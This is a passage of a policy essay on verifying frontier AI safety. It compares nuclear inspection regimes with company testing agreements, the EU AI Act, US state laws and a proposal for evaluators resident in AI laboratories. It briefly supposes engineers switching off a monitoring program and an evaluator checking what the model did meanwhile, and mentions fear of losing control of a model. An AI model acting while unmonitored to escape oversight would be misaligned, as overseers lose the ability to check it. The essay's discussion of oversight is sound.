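The Act excludes AI systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the American nuclear one. If a company sold one AI system to both hospitals and an army, the Act would still cover the hospital version, but it would not cover a system built only for the army, however dangerous. It probably would not cover a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own research either.

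Three American states have also passed laws for large developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has since January 2026 required them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

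| Question | American nuclear offer | Company testing agreements | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is covered? | The US government | The company | EU law, for models on the European market | State law, for large frontier developers |
| Who chooses what to examine? | The IAEA, from the US list | The institute, among the models offered | The European Commission | Mostly the company, through its own reports; auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
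| What can stay out? | Facilities with direct national security significance | Whatever the company doesn't offer | Purely military and national security uses | In California, companies may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents |
| Can the inspected party withdraw? | Yes, by removing a facility | Yes | Only by keeping the model off the European market | Not while the law applies to it |
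| What is the penalty? | The IAEA's Board can report a breach | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |

The state laws rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. Foreign governments can read the published frameworks but can't check them, and the confidential reports go to American officials. The federal government may also challenge the laws, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

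Binding duties in the leading country are still worth more to the rest of the world than voluntary ones. If an Illinois auditor found that a company had ignored its own safety rules, people in Japan would be a little safer even without a Japanese inspector, but they would depend on Illinois to enforce its law.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed national legislation that would go well beyond the state laws. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

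Resident evaluators could see things that occasional testers miss. An outside tester might receive a finished model two weeks before its release. A resident evaluator could learn that engineers had switched off a monitoring program because it slowed their work, and could ask what the model did while the monitoring was off. The American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory had a similar advantage.

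David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because a large company can afford lawyers, auditors and office space for evaluators more easily than a small rival can, and Anthropic would have an advantage if the rules resembled what it already does.

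But the plan targets frontier laboratories, so most small companies would avoid its costs, and parts of it would hurt Anthropic. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by the same amount, it would use up 28 to 42 percent of the average seven-month lead over China, while Chinese companies could continue. A company interested only in protecting its position would probably have left out the wait. Lawmakers could also reduce the danger of capture by letting the government, rather than the companies, choose the evaluators and set the tests.

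The evaluators would report to the American government, so the plan wouldn't give China or anyone else a right to inspect. It could make such a right easier to grant later, because companies would already have worked out where evaluators may go and how to protect secrets from them.

### What could persuade the leaders?

Fear of a rival produced the most intrusive nuclear inspections, but only after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limits. The United States and China have no AI limit to verify, and each sees the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As long as American officials believe this, they will see a limit mainly as a way for China to catch up. They may become more interested in a limit if the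 lead shrinks, or if they start to fear that a Chinese company might lose control of a model.

After an accident, governments may agree to report future ones without agreeing to be inspected. Following the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union, which had been slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl, signed it, but foreign inspectors did not gain a right to enter Soviet power stations. The AI accidents of 2026 were much smaller and have also led to promises about reporting, so it might take a very large accident to bring compulsory inspection.

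Market access is the most practical form of pressure, because it already works on companies. An American developer that wants European customers has to accept the European Commission's powers, whatever the US government's position on international oversight. Other countries could make similar demands, and would have more leverage if they acted together. A company might give up a single small market such as Portugal to keep inspectors out, but it would be more reluctant to lose the whole European Union, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

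The United States can also put pressure on Europe. In June 2026 an American export control decision led Anthropic to switch off two of its most capable models. Aerdts (2026), a junior economics minister answering questions from the Dutch parliament, confirmed that Dutch and other European users had suddenly lost access and that Europe had no say in it. Users everywhere else lost access too. If Europe threatened to ban an American model, Washington could reply that it was able to withdraw the model first. European governments would have a stronger position if they had good models of their own, which may be one reason why Macron wants both audits and a place in the race.

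### What holds them back?

Secrecy is a reasonable concern for both governments. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. For example, the American and Chinese institutes could run the same tests on a model that anyone can download and compare their results. They would find out whether they agreed on what counts as a dangerous result, and neither would have to let anyone into a laboratory.

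Military use is harder to handle, because armed forces may use nearly the same models as civilians. A narrow military exclusion like the one in the EU's AI Act would keep the civilian version open to inspection. The United States and China could insist on a much broader exclusion, and so far no other government has had the power to stop them.

The United States and China have the most capable AI models, and both are permanent members of the UN Security Council. Even if inspectors found something serious, either country could veto sanctions or any other binding measure. An AI inspectorate that depended on the Council for enforcement could therefore get penalties imposed on Brazil, for example, but not on the United States or China.

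The veto might also make inspection easier for these states to accept. American leaders were able to open the Savannah River vault partly because nothing inspectors found there could lead to UN sanctions. They could let inspectors into an AI laboratory on the same terms. If the inspectors found that a company had hidden a failed safety test, they could tell other governments, but the company could carry on unless its customers or the American government objected.
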